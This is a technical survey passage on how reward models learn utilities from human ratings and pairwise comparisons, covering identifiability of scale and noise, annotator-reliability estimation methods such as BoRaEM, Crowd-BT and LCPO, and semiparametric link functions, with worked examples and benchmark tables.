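Ratings seem to offer a way to resolve the ambiguities in comparisons, because they measure each item against something besides other items. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) works out what ratings add. Its reward model gives each answer a utility r and its own noise scale s, which covers both disagreement between people and one person's errors. The first proposition restates two of the three ambiguities for this model. Adding a constant to every r, or multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number, does not change any comparison probability.

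Their remedy is to ask whether each answer exceeds two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, which they call anchors. This amounts to a rating of bad, middling or good. If q₁ is the chance that an answer rates above bad and q₂ the chance that it rates good, then

q₁ = Φ((r − τ₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((r − τ₂)/s).

Let z₁ and z₂ be the normal scores of these chances, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. That leaves two equations in two unknowns, and the solution is

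s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

For example, with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5, the person rated item A above bad 93% of the time and rated it good 69% of the time. The normal scores for these percentages are 1.5 and 0.5, so s = 1/(1.5 − 0.5) = 1 and r = −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, as it should be.

The spacing of the thresholds affects how much data this takes. With thresholds at −0.05 and 0.05, item B would land in the middle category 4% of the time if the noise scale were 1 and 2% if it were 2, so the analyst would have to estimate the noise from a rare event. Fang and colleagues note that very extreme thresholds are no better, because nearly all answers then fall on the same side.

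This solution doesn't use comparisons, and they don't help in the theorem that bounds the trained model's error. That bound depends entirely on the ratings, and the comparisons only add sampling error to it, so the same argument without them would give a smaller bound. The theory therefore shows that ratings with known thresholds are enough, but not that combining them with comparisons is better.

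### What happens when the thresholds are free

The result depends mostly on the thresholds being known. If they were at −1 and 1 instead, the same ratings of A would give s = 2 and r = 2. Doubling the thresholds, the utilities and the noise together leaves every rating probability and every comparison probability unchanged, and so does adding 10 to all the thresholds and utilities. No experiment could determine where the thresholds "really" are, because utility has no units until someone chooses them. Fixing two thresholds sets the units, much as assigning 0 and 100 to the freezing and boiling points of water set the Celsius scale.

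Ratings still determine the ratio of two items' noise scales, whatever the choice of units. Suppose the person rates item D bad 23% of the time, middling 17% and good 60%. Its normal scores are 0.75 and 0.25, which are half as far apart as A's, so D's noise scale is twice A's wherever the thresholds lie, though the two items have the same utility. This conclusion requires at least two thresholds, and the person must keep them the same for both items. A plain thumbs up or down has only one threshold, so it gives one number per item and can't separate a mediocre item from a good but noisy one.

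Fang and colleagues use the same noise scale for an answer whether people rate it or compare it. As the earlier experiments suggest, ratings and comparisons often differ in accuracy, so let ratings have noise scale t and comparisons noise scale s, each the same for all items. For any one threshold τ, the normal score of the chance that A rates above it is (u(A) − τ)/t, and the score for B is (u(B) − τ)/t. Subtracting removes the threshold:

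z(A) − z(B) = (u(A) − u(B))/t.

The comparison of A with B gives the same gap in the other unit:

√2 × Φ⁻¹(P(A beats B)) = (u(A) − u(B))/s,

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into its normal score. Dividing the second line by the first gives t/s. So the ratio of the two noise scales is identifiable, provided A and B differ in utility.

Suppose a person rates A good 69% of the time and B good 31% of the time, and picks A over B 92% of the time. The gap between A and B is then one unit of rating noise and two units of comparison noise, so ratings must be twice as noisy as comparisons. The answers don't determine the size of the gap itself, because a gap of 1 with rating noise of 1 and comparison noise of 0.5 predicts the same answers as a gap of 10 with noise of 10 and 5. This is why Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues could fit the noise ratio c from their data but had to set the unit themselves.

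The ratio also tests the model, because the pair A and B must give the same value as the pair B and C. If the values differ, the noise varies between items, the noise has a different shape from the one assumed, or the two kinds of answer reflect different utilities.

The sign of the calculated ratio is similarly ambiguous. If the ratings favour A and the comparisons favour B, the ratio is negative, which shows that the person has reversed one of the two scales but not which one. If they reversed both, the ratio is positive and the reversal goes undetected. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources of data determine more together than either does alone if each settles something that the other leaves open, but they add that most sources they studied have similar ambiguities. Ratings and comparisons also have similar ambiguities. They help to calibrate each other, but neither determines the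 zero or the unit.

### The anchor experiments

Existing preference datasets rarely include the ratings that the two-anchor method needs, so Fang and colleagues took scores from Skywork, a reward model, or from two DeepSeek language models acting as judges. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. The zero and unit of the trained model's scale therefore come from another AI system.

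The models were trained on four datasets in which several judges compared each pair. The judges were people in three of the datasets and ten reward models in the fourth, PersonalLLM. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for base models with one billion and eight billion parameters. "Variable noise" is the model that learns a noise scale for each answer without anchors.

| Training data, model size | Bradley-Terry | Variable noise | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-Flash anchors |
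|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 70.3% |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 87.6% |

Learning a noise scale without anchors helped in half of these cases and hurt in the other half. Adding anchors to that model usually helped. With Skywork anchors, accuracy rose by 18.9 points for the smaller model trained on MultiPref and by 4.6 to 6.2 points in three other cases, but hardly changed in the remaining two.

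These gains can't come from fixing the zero and the unit, because accuracy depends only on which of two answers has the higher r, and neither a shift nor a positive rescaling changes that. Fang and colleagues also report two measures of how well the predicted probabilities match the judges' votes, but the same changes don't affect those probabilities. The improvement most plausibly comes from information about good answers that the external judges supplied. Skywork on its own scores 93.1% on RewardBench, higher than any of the models trained using it. All of the baselines learned from comparisons alone, so a fairer test would have given a Bradley-Terry model the same external labels.

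The labels also do not match the theory. The proof requires the chance that an answer exceeds each threshold, but Skywork gives each answer one fixed score, so the labels for that answer never vary. In the rating part of the training, the fitted noise scale therefore measures how poorly the network predicts Skywork's score rather than how much people disagree.

The simulations avoid this problem because Fang and colleagues drew the labels from the true noisy utilities. The two-anchor model recovered both the utilities and the noise scales, and it still beat the variable-noise model with up to 40% of the labels corrupted. These results are better evidence for the proposition, though the simulated data satisfy every assumption.

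### Which ambiguities matter

Whether an ambiguity does any harm depends on what the utilities are for. Skalse and colleagues give a simple test: the data are good enough for a purpose if every set of utilities that fits them leads to the same result. Applied to three common purposes, the test gives these verdicts:

| What is unknown | Ranking one person's items | Averaging one person's utilities over risks | Adding up utilities across people |
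|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Unit | harmless | harmless | harmful |
| Shape of the link | harmless | harmful | harmful |
| Sign | harmful | harmful | harmful |

The table assumes that all pairs share one increasing link. An unknown zero doesn't affect comparisons between options, because it shifts every option's value by the same amount. The same is true of the separate constants that reward models have for each prompt, as long as language models are compared on the same prompts. An unknown zero would matter for asking which of two people is better off, because that question compares levels instead of gaps.

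The shape of the link matters when a choice involves risk. In the 70-80-90 example, a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise is better on average than B for certain if p exceeds d₂/(d₁ + d₂). Under the logistic link this break-even point is 0.62, so a 70% chance of A is worth taking. If d₁ is only a tenth of d₂, the break-even point is 0.91 and the same gamble is a bad one. Any ratio d₁/d₂ between 0 and 1 fits the data, so the comparisons alone don't settle whether to take the gamble. If the analyst also assumes that small errors are more common than large ones, the break-even point lies between 0.60 and 0.67, and the gamble is worth taking. Even without that assumption, a gamble with a 50% chance of A is worse than B under every link.

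Whitfill and Slocum offer evidence that the logistic link gets the sizes of utility gaps wrong. Their model trained on stated amounts of money predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. But comparisons don't determine the unit of utility, so the test is fair only if the second model's utilities are first rescaled to match the amounts. They also point out that the stated amounts do not follow a logistic distribution. This is not evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes a logistic distribution only for the error in a single comparison, not for the gaps across different pairs.

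For one person, the unit of utility matters only when utility has to be weighed against something outside the scale. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, infer an expert's beliefs by asking which of two values is more plausible, and take utility to be the logarithm of probability. If the expert thinks one value is twice as likely as another, doubling the utilities makes it four times as likely. A confident but careless expert and a hesitant but careful one give the same answers, so Mikkola and colleagues have to assume both the form and the size of the noise. RLHF has a milder version of the problem, because developers usually subtract a penalty when the language model drifts too far from its starting point, and doubling every utility has the same effect as halving that penalty.

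The missing unit causes the most trouble when comparing preferences across people. Suppose one person prefers A to B in 76% of comparisons and another prefers B to A in 92%. The gaps between A and B are then 1 and 2, each measured in units of that person's own noise. If both people are equally noisy, B has the higher total. If the first person's noise scale is three times the second's, the gaps are 3 and 2 in the second person's units, and A has the higher total. We cannot tell from their answers which is true. Setting β to 1 for everyone assumes equal noise, so it treats more consistent people as if they cared more.

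Asking both people for ratings doesn't help either, because each person has their own thresholds, which rescale with that person's unit of utility. An analyst can get a common unit by assuming that "good" marks the same level of utility for everyone, or that everyone's utilities have the same spread, as Whitfill and Slocum did when they rescaled each labeller's amounts. The answers can't confirm either assumption.

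Mikhailiuk and colleagues put 4,159 images from four collections, each with its own rating scale, on one quality scale by asking people to compare images from different collections. This method cannot put two people's preferences on one scale, because neither person can compare their own liking for an item with the other's.

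## Estimating reliability and use of the rating scale

An analyst may know that the noise is logistic or normal without knowing how reliable each person is or where each person's thresholds lie. The analyst then has to estimate these from the answers, along with the utilities. When many people judge the same items and share the same utilities, each person's answers help show how accurate the others are.

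The assumption that everyone shares the same utilities is strong, and it makes a person with unusual tastes look unreliable. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2019) relaxes it by letting each person's utilities differ from a common set. Most of the methods below keep the assumption.

### Where the information comes from

Questions with known answers give the most direct evidence of a rater's reliability. For a large dataset of face comparisons, workers picked the older of two faces, and those who failed on pairs with a large age gap were removed. Such easy pairs catch people who aren't paying attention, but they are weak evidence of accuracy on close pairs. Estimates based on few questions are also rough. Someone who gets 16 of 20 right has an estimated accuracy of 80%, with a standard error of nine percentage points.

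The correct answers to preference questions are rarely known, so analysts also estimate reliability by repeating questions. But someone who picks the better item 20% of the time repeats their answers as often as someone who picks it 80% of the time, so repeating questions can't distinguish an accurate person from one who usually picks the worse item.

Agreement between people reveals more. Suppose three people judge the same long list of pairs. The first agrees with the second on 74% of pairs and with the third on 66%, and the second and third agree on 62%. If p is a person's accuracy, let x = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a random one. When errors are independent and each person is equally accurate on every pair,

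2 × (agreement of persons 1 and 2) − 1 = x₁x₂.

The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives x₁² = 0.64, so x₁ is 0.8 and the first person is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second person and 70% for the third. It needs no answer key, but it has a second solution, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. Errors that people share, such as a common liking for long answers, raise agreement and make everyone look more accurate than they are.

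People in large projects often judge different pairs, which rules out this calculation. The analyst can instead fit one set of utilities to everybody's answers, along with a reliability for each person that measures how closely their answers follow the shared utilities.

### BoRaEM step by step

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents BoRaEM, an algorithm for this joint fit designed for comparisons by crowdworkers. Its error model is Bradley-Terry with a separate reliability β(s) for each person s. This reliability ranges from −1, for someone who reverses the ordinary Bradley-Terry model's answers, to 1, for someone who follows that model.

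The likelihood is awkward to maximise because the unknown reliabilities multiply the unknown utilities. BoRaEM gets round this with expectation-maximisation (EM), a method that invents extra unobserved quantities to make the problem easier, then alternates between estimating them and updating the parameters. Here each comparison gets one extra variable, ω, from a distribution called Pólya-Gamma. Write η for β(s) times the utility of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one. If ω were known, the log-likelihood of the comparison would be a parabola,

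η/2 − ωη²/2,

and parabolas are easy to maximise.

The expectation step replaces ω with its expected value under the current estimates:

κ = tanh(η/2) / (2η), or 1/4 when η is zero.

The maximisation step holds these values fixed and alternates between two updates. With the reliabilities fixed, the best utilities solve a set of linear equations. With the utilities fixed, the best reliability for a person is

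β(s) = Σd / (2Σκd²),

where d is the estimated utility of the item the person chose minus that of the item they rejected, and the sums run over that person's comparisons. Choosing the better item adds to the numerator and choosing the worse one subtracts from it.

In practice, Shejole and colleagues add a prior that pulls reliabilities towards zero, which changes the denominator to 2(Σκd² + 1). For example, suppose items A, B and C have current utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and a person has a current reliability of 0.8. The person picks A over B, B over C, A over C, and then C over B. The values of d are 1, 1, 2 and −1, so Σd is 3. Σκd² is 1.54, so the new reliability is 3/5.08, or 0.59. Forty answers in the same proportions would give 0.91, because the prior matters less with more data. If the person had given the opposite answer all four times, the new reliability would be −0.59, and the next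 update of the utilities would count each of their choices as evidence for the item they rejected.

The algorithm starts with all utilities at zero and all reliabilities at 0.8. It has to update the utilities first, because every rater looks random when all the items have equal utility.

Comparisons don't determine the zero point or unit of utility, so after each round BoRaEM shifts the utilities so that they average zero and rescales them to a root mean square of 1. If a round ends with utilities of 2, 0 and −2, the program divides them by 1.63 and multiplies every reliability by 1.63, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

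### What the convergence theorem covers

Shejole and colleagues show that the likelihood never falls from one round to the next and that the estimates settle at a stationary point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement. That point may be only a local maximum. Their theorem also bounds the distance between any local solution of a maximisation step and the best solution of that step. It doesn't guarantee that the final utilities are close to the true ones, or even that they have the highest likelihood.

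The theorem's conditions are also far from practice. The theorem requires every utility to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, but the program rescales utilities to a typical size of 1. With utilities in the theorem's range, the largest possible gap is 0.2, so even a person with a reliability of 1 picks the better item at most 55% of the time.

Two more conditions are hard to satisfy together. The proof assumes that no person's comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A, which limits each person to fewer different pairs than there are items. It also requires the total number of comparisons to be a very large multiple of the number of people times the number of items. For the face data that product is 37 million, but the dataset has only 250,249 comparisons. The evidence for BoRaEM therefore has to come from experiments.

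### BoRaEM against Crowd-BT

The main alternative is Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013. It gives each person a probability q of reporting the answer that the Bradley-Terry model generates. Otherwise they report the opposite:

P(s picks A over B) = q(s) × σ(u(A) − u(B)) + (1 − q(s)) × σ(u(B) − u(A)),

where σ is the logistic curve. A person with q at one half answers at random, and one with q at zero reverses everything.

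The two models predict different answers from an unreliable person on an easy question. The table compares two people who do equally well when the gap is 1.

| Gap in utility | BoRaEM, β = 0.5 | Crowd-BT, q = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 82% | 74% |
| 6 | 95% | 76% |
| 10 | 99% | 76% |

BoRaEM models a rater who has trouble telling similar items apart but still gets obvious pairs right, while Crowd-BT models one who misreads the question or clicks the wrong button about a quarter of the time, however obvious the pair. Real crowds probably contain both kinds of rater.

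Shejole and colleagues tested the methods on the face comparisons and on a smaller set of judgements about which of two passages was harder to read. They measured rank correlation with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Method | Face ages | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.5754 | 0.3407 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.5787 | 0.3779 |
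| BoRaEM | 0.5795 | 0.3698 |

BoRaEM ordered 79.21% of face pairs correctly by age, and plain Bradley-Terry ordered 79.01%. The dataset's creators had already removed the worst workers, and each face appeared in about 55 comparisons, so reliability estimates had little to correct. Reliability mattered more for reading difficulty, where Crowd-BT came first. An earlier method with the same error model as BoRaEM but a slower algorithm scored almost the same on both tasks. It took 83 seconds on the faces, while BoRaEM took under seven, so the new algorithm mainly saves time.

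The differences grew when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data, who made up as much as 44.4% of all workers. In three separate tests, the spammers chose at random, always picked the same side of the screen, or reversed their answers, and a fourth test mixed all three types. BoRaEM and its close relatives held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while plain Bradley-Terry deteriorated badly.

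Estimating reliability can also make results worse. In simulations with few comparisons and no reversed answerers, plain Bradley-Terry did better than BoRaEM and Crowd-BT, because there were too few answers to estimate an extra parameter for each person well.

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, found a similar pattern with a model called BBQ. In BBQ, a person follows the Bradley-Terry model with some probability and otherwise flips a coin. This is Crowd-BT with q restricted to values from one half upwards, so BBQ can ignore a reversed answerer but can't turn their answers round. The researchers repeatedly resampled the people in a study of 28 image-compression systems and checked how often each method picked the official winner:

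| People included | Plain Bradley-Terry, with priors | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed vision and display checks | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Everyone | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

Modelling reliability helped almost not at all when the raters were screened. All three methods produced nearly equally accurate full rankings, so the benefit was mostly in identifying the winner. The company that Aczel and Theis worked for sells this kind of evaluation and funded the study, as the paper discloses.

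### Why most people have to be honest

BoRaEM can identify someone who answers in reverse only by comparing them with other people. Comparisons don't determine the sign of the utilities, so it is impossible to tell from the data which group has the order right. In practice, the direction depends on the starting point. When every reliability starts at the same positive value, the first estimate of the utilities is roughly a majority vote. People who disagree with it then receive negative reliabilities, so their answers count in reverse and strengthen the majority's order.

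Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, simulated this process for a reward model that learns from several experts, each of whom judges different pairs. They proved that the utilities and reliabilities are identifiable up to a shift, a scale and a sign, provided that the comparisons link all the items and the experts overlap enough. Then they counted how often training found the right sign in 200 runs:

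| Experts | Utilities start at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When the utilities started at zero, the learned direction always matched the majority of experts, even when the majority was wrong. In another test, with ten experts in every possible mixture, training succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, and did no better than chance when the two were tied. Experts who answered at random had little influence on the direction. When the utilities started at large random values, the first updates followed whichever experts happened to agree with those values.

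Every expert in these simulations answered the same number of questions. In a real project, a few prolific workers who have misread the instructions could outvote a larger number of occasional ones, because the first fit gives every answer equal weight, regardless of who gave it.

The spammer tests on face ages stayed within this limit, because even 44.4% is a minority. Another experiment by Shejole and colleagues is harder to interpret. They drew reliabilities uniformly from −1 to 1, so honest and reversed answerers were about equally common, and BoRaEM still recovered the order well. They also report that starting every reliability at −0.8 works as well as starting at 0.8, although the model's symmetry means the negative start should produce the reversed ranking. Both results require some further rule for choosing the direction of the ranking.

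A few questions with known answers would supply such a rule. They only have to show which of two opposite rankings is right, so they don't need to measure anyone's reliability precisely.

### A separate reliability for each kind of feedback

A person can be careful in one task and careless in another. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied a robot that learns what a person values from three kinds of feedback: demonstrations of a route, comparisons of two routes, and decisions about when to stop the robot. They fitted a separate reliability value for each kind, whereas earlier work had often set reliability to 1 for all of them.

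Their calibration method assigns people a goal, because the researchers don't know people's own preferences. They tell the person how much each colour of square on a grid is worth and ask for feedback that serves this goal. Since the utilities are known, they only have to estimate the reliability, which they do by maximum likelihood. In the simulations, five answers for each of four assigned goals were enough. The robot then inferred the utilities for an unknown goal from five answers. When the simulated person was very noisy, the robot chose much better with the fitted reliability than with the default, and almost as well as with the true value.

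Overestimating reliability did much more damage than underestimating it. Suppose the analyst thinks A is equally likely to be one unit better or one unit worse than B, and the person picks the worse item by mistake. The odds in favour of the wrong conclusion become exp(β), where β is the assumed reliability. They are 1.2 to 1 if β is 0.2, 2.7 to 1 if it is 1, and 148 to 1 if it is 5. Assuming too little reliability instead makes the analyst learn slowly.

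Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that underestimating a person's reliability is harmless when the person never errs, because the true utilities then have the highest likelihood at any assumed reliability. This claim is too strong, since doubling all the true utilities would make the same correct answers even more probable. The conclusion is safer for the order of the items than for the sizes of the gaps between their utilities.

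It also applies to interpreting answers, and may not apply to choosing questions. Goldberger and Rudi found the opposite pattern when selecting the best few items, where underestimating accuracy wasted the budget by moving on to comparisons too early. Ghosal and colleagues saw something similar when the robot chose its own questions. With a simulated person who gave excellent comparisons and poor demonstrations, the default value underrated the comparisons, and using the right reliability to pick questions was especially important. Even when all kinds of feedback were equally reliable, the best kind to ask for depended on how reliable they were, with demonstrations revealing the most at high reliability and comparisons at low reliability.

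A fitted reliability can partly make up for errors that the model leaves out. It improved the results for simulated people who were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moment of a route. It did not help for those who were too optimistic about where their moves would lead, and a model of the actual bias often did far better.

In a small test with real people, seven users gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned goals, using controls that were deliberately imprecise for the demonstrations. Estimating reliability helped with the demonstrations but made no difference to the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was largest when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request. These results depend on people pursuing an assigned goal as carefully as their own.

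### Learning how people use the scale

With ratings, each person's thresholds are also unknown. We can't tell a strict judge from an unenthusiastic one using ratings of one item, but we can using ratings of several. In the earlier example, the lenient and strict judges have thresholds for "good" of 0.5 and 1.5. The lenient judge calls A good 69% of the time and B good 31% of the time, while the strict judge does so 31% and 7% of the time. Converted to normal scores, the strict judge's rates are lower by 1 for both items. The same shift for every item suggests a different threshold, while a shift for A alone would suggest a different opinion of A.

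If people have rated different items, an analyst can look at how each person spreads their ratings over the scale, as *How should we aggregate ratings?* (2024) proposes. This works best when everyone has rated a similar mix of good and bad items, because a critic who reviews only excellent films would look lenient.

Many corrections assume each person's scores are a shifted or stretched version of a common scale, and these corrections can backfire. John Langford, who was a chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, tried normalising reviewers' scores and found that it generally did significant harm. Such failures have led many researchers to discard the numbers and keep only each person's ranking.

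Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that reducing ratings to rankings discards useful information even if nothing is known about how people use the scale. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two papers, and a coin toss decides who gets which. Each reviewer gives better papers higher scores but may otherwise use any scale at all. Each reviewer's ranking contains only one paper and so gives no information, which means an analyst with only rankings has to guess which paper is better and is right half the time.

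Now suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the better paper leads by 0.8. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse paper, the scores are 0.7 and 0.3, and the worse paper leads by 0.4. Picking the paper with the higher score is therefore right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

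But the lead is larger when the higher-scored paper is the better one, and this holds for any two increasing scales on which a wrong lead is possible. Each reviewer would score the better paper higher, so its leads over the worse paper under the two assignments add up to more than zero. Wang and Shah use this by picking the higher-scored paper with probability (1 + w)/2, where w grows with the lead, such as w = lead/(1 + lead). In the example, this rule is right 72% of the time under the first assignment and 36% under the second, an average of 54%.

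The rule has to be random, because Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats guessing for every pair of scales. Their result also doesn't guarantee any minimum improvement over guessing. If the lenient reviewer's scores were 0.90 and 0.89, and the strict reviewer's 0.11 and 0.10, the success rate would be 50.2%. The theorem therefore refutes the idea that uncalibrated scores are useless, but it doesn't show that they are very useful. Wang and Shah extend the approach to larger groups of reviewers and to rankings, but they restrict their claims to settings such as peer review, where people take enough care for their scores and rankings to agree.

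*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies how many more ratings are needed to rank items when users' thresholds are unknown, assuming that all users agree on the order and make no errors. Each user has one threshold and gives a thumbs up to every item above it. A user can separate two items only if their threshold falls between them, so users with identical thresholds add nothing to one another's ratings. A complete ranking therefore requires a user with a threshold between each pair of adjacent items, and an analyst can't tell where a user's threshold is without asking for at least one rating.

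If the utilities are random, the expected number of users needed for a perfect ranking is infinite, even for a short list. A gap that covers a share g of the thresholds takes 1/g users on average to split, and very small gaps are common enough to make the average of 1/g infinite. Villemaud and colleagues therefore ask how close the ranking gets. They add up how many places each item could move between the two most different rankings that fit the ratings. For n items and a much larger number of users m, the expected total is about

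(2n²/m) × D,

where D is 1 if items and thresholds have the same distribution and larger otherwise. With 100 items, 1,000 users leave a total of about 20 places. It takes 10,000 users to bring this down to 2, which is one pair of neighbours in doubt. Sorting 100 items by error-free comparisons takes fewer than 700 questions.

The factor D grows quickly if many items lie where few people have thresholds. If nearly all the answers from a good chatbot are above everyone's threshold, thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings can't rank them, no matter how many people rate them. Villemaud and colleagues recommend asking for comparisons when a fine ranking matters, or wording rating questions so that people's thresholds fall among the items.

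The contrast with comparisons depends heavily on the absence of errors, but real people struggle to compare near-ties. Under Thurstone's model with a noise scale of 1, it would take about 125,000 comparisons of two items 0.01 units apart for the win rate to differ from one half by two standard errors. Noise also gives ratings some of the variety that the theorem gets from different thresholds, because a single person whose perceptions fluctuate will sometimes put the better of two close items above the threshold and the worse one below it.

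### Weighting annotators when training language models

Developers can estimate reliability while they train a language model, so that doubtful judgements have less influence. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, adapt the Crowd-BT error model to this purpose. Their method, LCPO, estimates the chance that each recorded choice is correct from two numbers: the annotator's reliability q and the probability p that the language model being trained currently gives to that choice. The chance is

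w = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

When an annotator's reliability q is 0.9 and the model gives their choice a probability p of 0.5, w is 0.9. Training moves p towards w. If p is only 0.1, w is 0.5, so the choice moves the model at most to treating the pair as a toss-up. If p is 0.01, w is 0.08 and the choice hardly moves the model. The annotator's new reliability is the average w of their choices.

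Cao and colleagues prove that repeating this update leads to the true reliability if the model already predicts the true preferences perfectly and those preferences are not all 50/50. In training, however, the model has to learn the preferences from the same noisy choices, so an early mistake by the model can make a correct annotator look wrong.

In the main experiments, LCPO improved all four training methods tested. With direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the Mistral model, the length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. This gain depends heavily on the starting reliability, which was 0.9. Starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave win rates between 30.9% and 31.4%.

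The gain also doesn't come from telling good annotators from bad ones, because the training data did not record who made each choice. Cao and colleagues treated all the choices as one annotator's, so LCPO learned a single error rate for the whole dataset. In a separate test with two simulated annotators, one with added noise, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones, with GPT-4o's choices treated as correct.

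Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use data in which several people judged each pair. For each annotator, they estimate a table of the chances of answering "A", "tie" or "B" for each possible true preference. EM alternates between inferring the true preferences from these tables and updating the tables from the inferred preferences. An annotator's reliability is their average chance of giving the right answer. Unlike BoRaEM, this model has no utilities, so the tie category is its only allowance for annotators who happened to get the closest pairs.

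The method then drops the pairs it classifies as ties and weights the others by the level of agreement among reliable annotators. A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a pair on which five equally reliable annotators split three to two gets 0.51, whereas ordinary training would treat the two pairs alike.

Huang and colleagues tested this with three training methods, two base models and two datasets, and it improved 32 of the 36 benchmark scores, many of them only slightly. For DPO on a Llama model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. It was 37.5% with estimated reliability alone and 35.8% with agreement weights alone, so most of the improvement came from inferring better labels and discarding ties. The share of ties in that dataset rose from 12% to 29%, so the method also trained on fewer and clearer pairs. Dropping the pairs that annotators said they were least confident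 about gave a win rate of 36.1%, so simple filtering explains only part of the gain.

The estimated reliabilities of the 227 annotators in that dataset averaged 0.65, but some fell below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that most of these low-scoring annotators had judged very few pairs, so their scores reflected too little data and not necessarily poor judgement. A prior like BoRaEM's would make such scores less extreme by pulling them towards a set value, but if that value is zero, newcomers have little influence until they have judged more pairs.

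The other dataset, a version of HelpSteer2, did not identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues used the position of each judgement in the record as a stand-in for the person, and estimated reliabilities from 0.48 to 0.70 for the six positions. Scores differed systematically between positions, so position carries some information. But if several people filled the same position, its reliability is an average over them, and a careful annotator's judgements get less weight when a careless annotator shared the position.

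## Learning preferences without assuming the shape of the noise

Estimating a person's reliability or thresholds requires knowing the form of the link function. An analyst who doesn't know it can use win rates to order the items but can learn little about the sizes of the gaps between them, as in the example with win rates of 70%, 80% and 90%. Analysts can learn more if they have measured some features of the items, such as size or price, or recorded how long each choice took.

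### Features as a ruler

Suppose someone chooses between flats that differ in size and distance from work. They take a flat that is 10 square metres larger 80% of the time, and one that is 2 kilometres closer 80% of the time. If all pairs share one increasing link function from utility gaps to win rates, equal win rates mean equal gaps in utility, so a kilometre is worth 5 square metres to this person. The analyst can then convert any difference between two flats into square metres and plot the win rate against it to get the link function.

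Statisticians call the converted difference an index. They call the model semiparametric because a few numbers describe the utilities while the link function can have any rising shape. The method replaces an assumption about noise with the assumption that ten extra square metres are worth the same in a small flat as in a large one. If they are worth less in a large one, the plotted curve will combine the person's errors with their declining interest in space.

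*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) traces the approach back to several econometric estimators. Manski's 1975 estimator picks the feature weights that correctly predict the most of a person's choices. It assumes only that the better item wins more than half the time, so every pair can have its own link function. But its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of choices, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four.

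Later estimators assume that all pairs share one link function. For each set of weights, Cosslett (1983) finds the rising curve that makes the observed choices most probable, then picks the weights with the highest resulting likelihood. Han (1987) does not estimate the curve and instead looks at two comparisons at a time. If the person chose the first flat in one comparison and rejected the first flat in another, the first flat's advantage was probably larger in the comparison where it was chosen. Han picks the weights for which this holds most often. Klein and Spady (1993) estimate the win rate at each value of the index by averaging the choices at nearby values. With enough data, their estimates have the lowest variance possible without knowing the link function, while Han's are less precise.

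### How much the features have to vary

Measured features rarely explain everything a person likes about an item. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, therefore give each item a utility of its own and let features of the comparison shift the choice:

P(A beats B) = F(u(A) − u(B) + γx).

F is an unknown link function, x is a feature and γ is its weight. Song and colleagues have sport in mind, where x might be home advantage. For preferences, price is a natural choice, so here x is how many euros cheaper wine A is than wine B.

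They give four conditions under which unlimited data would reveal the utilities and the weights:

- One feature varies continuously and helps the item it favours. Price qualifies, but home advantage doesn't, because a team plays either at home or away.
- This feature varies enough to outweigh everything else in the comparison, including the noise, in both directions.
- The noise averages zero and doesn't depend on the features.
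- The other features vary in ways that the items' own utilities can't reproduce. If a wine always has the same label, no data can separate the appeal of the label from the appeal of the wine.

The analyst also has to set one item's utility to zero and γ to 1. The utilities and the noise are then measured in euros.

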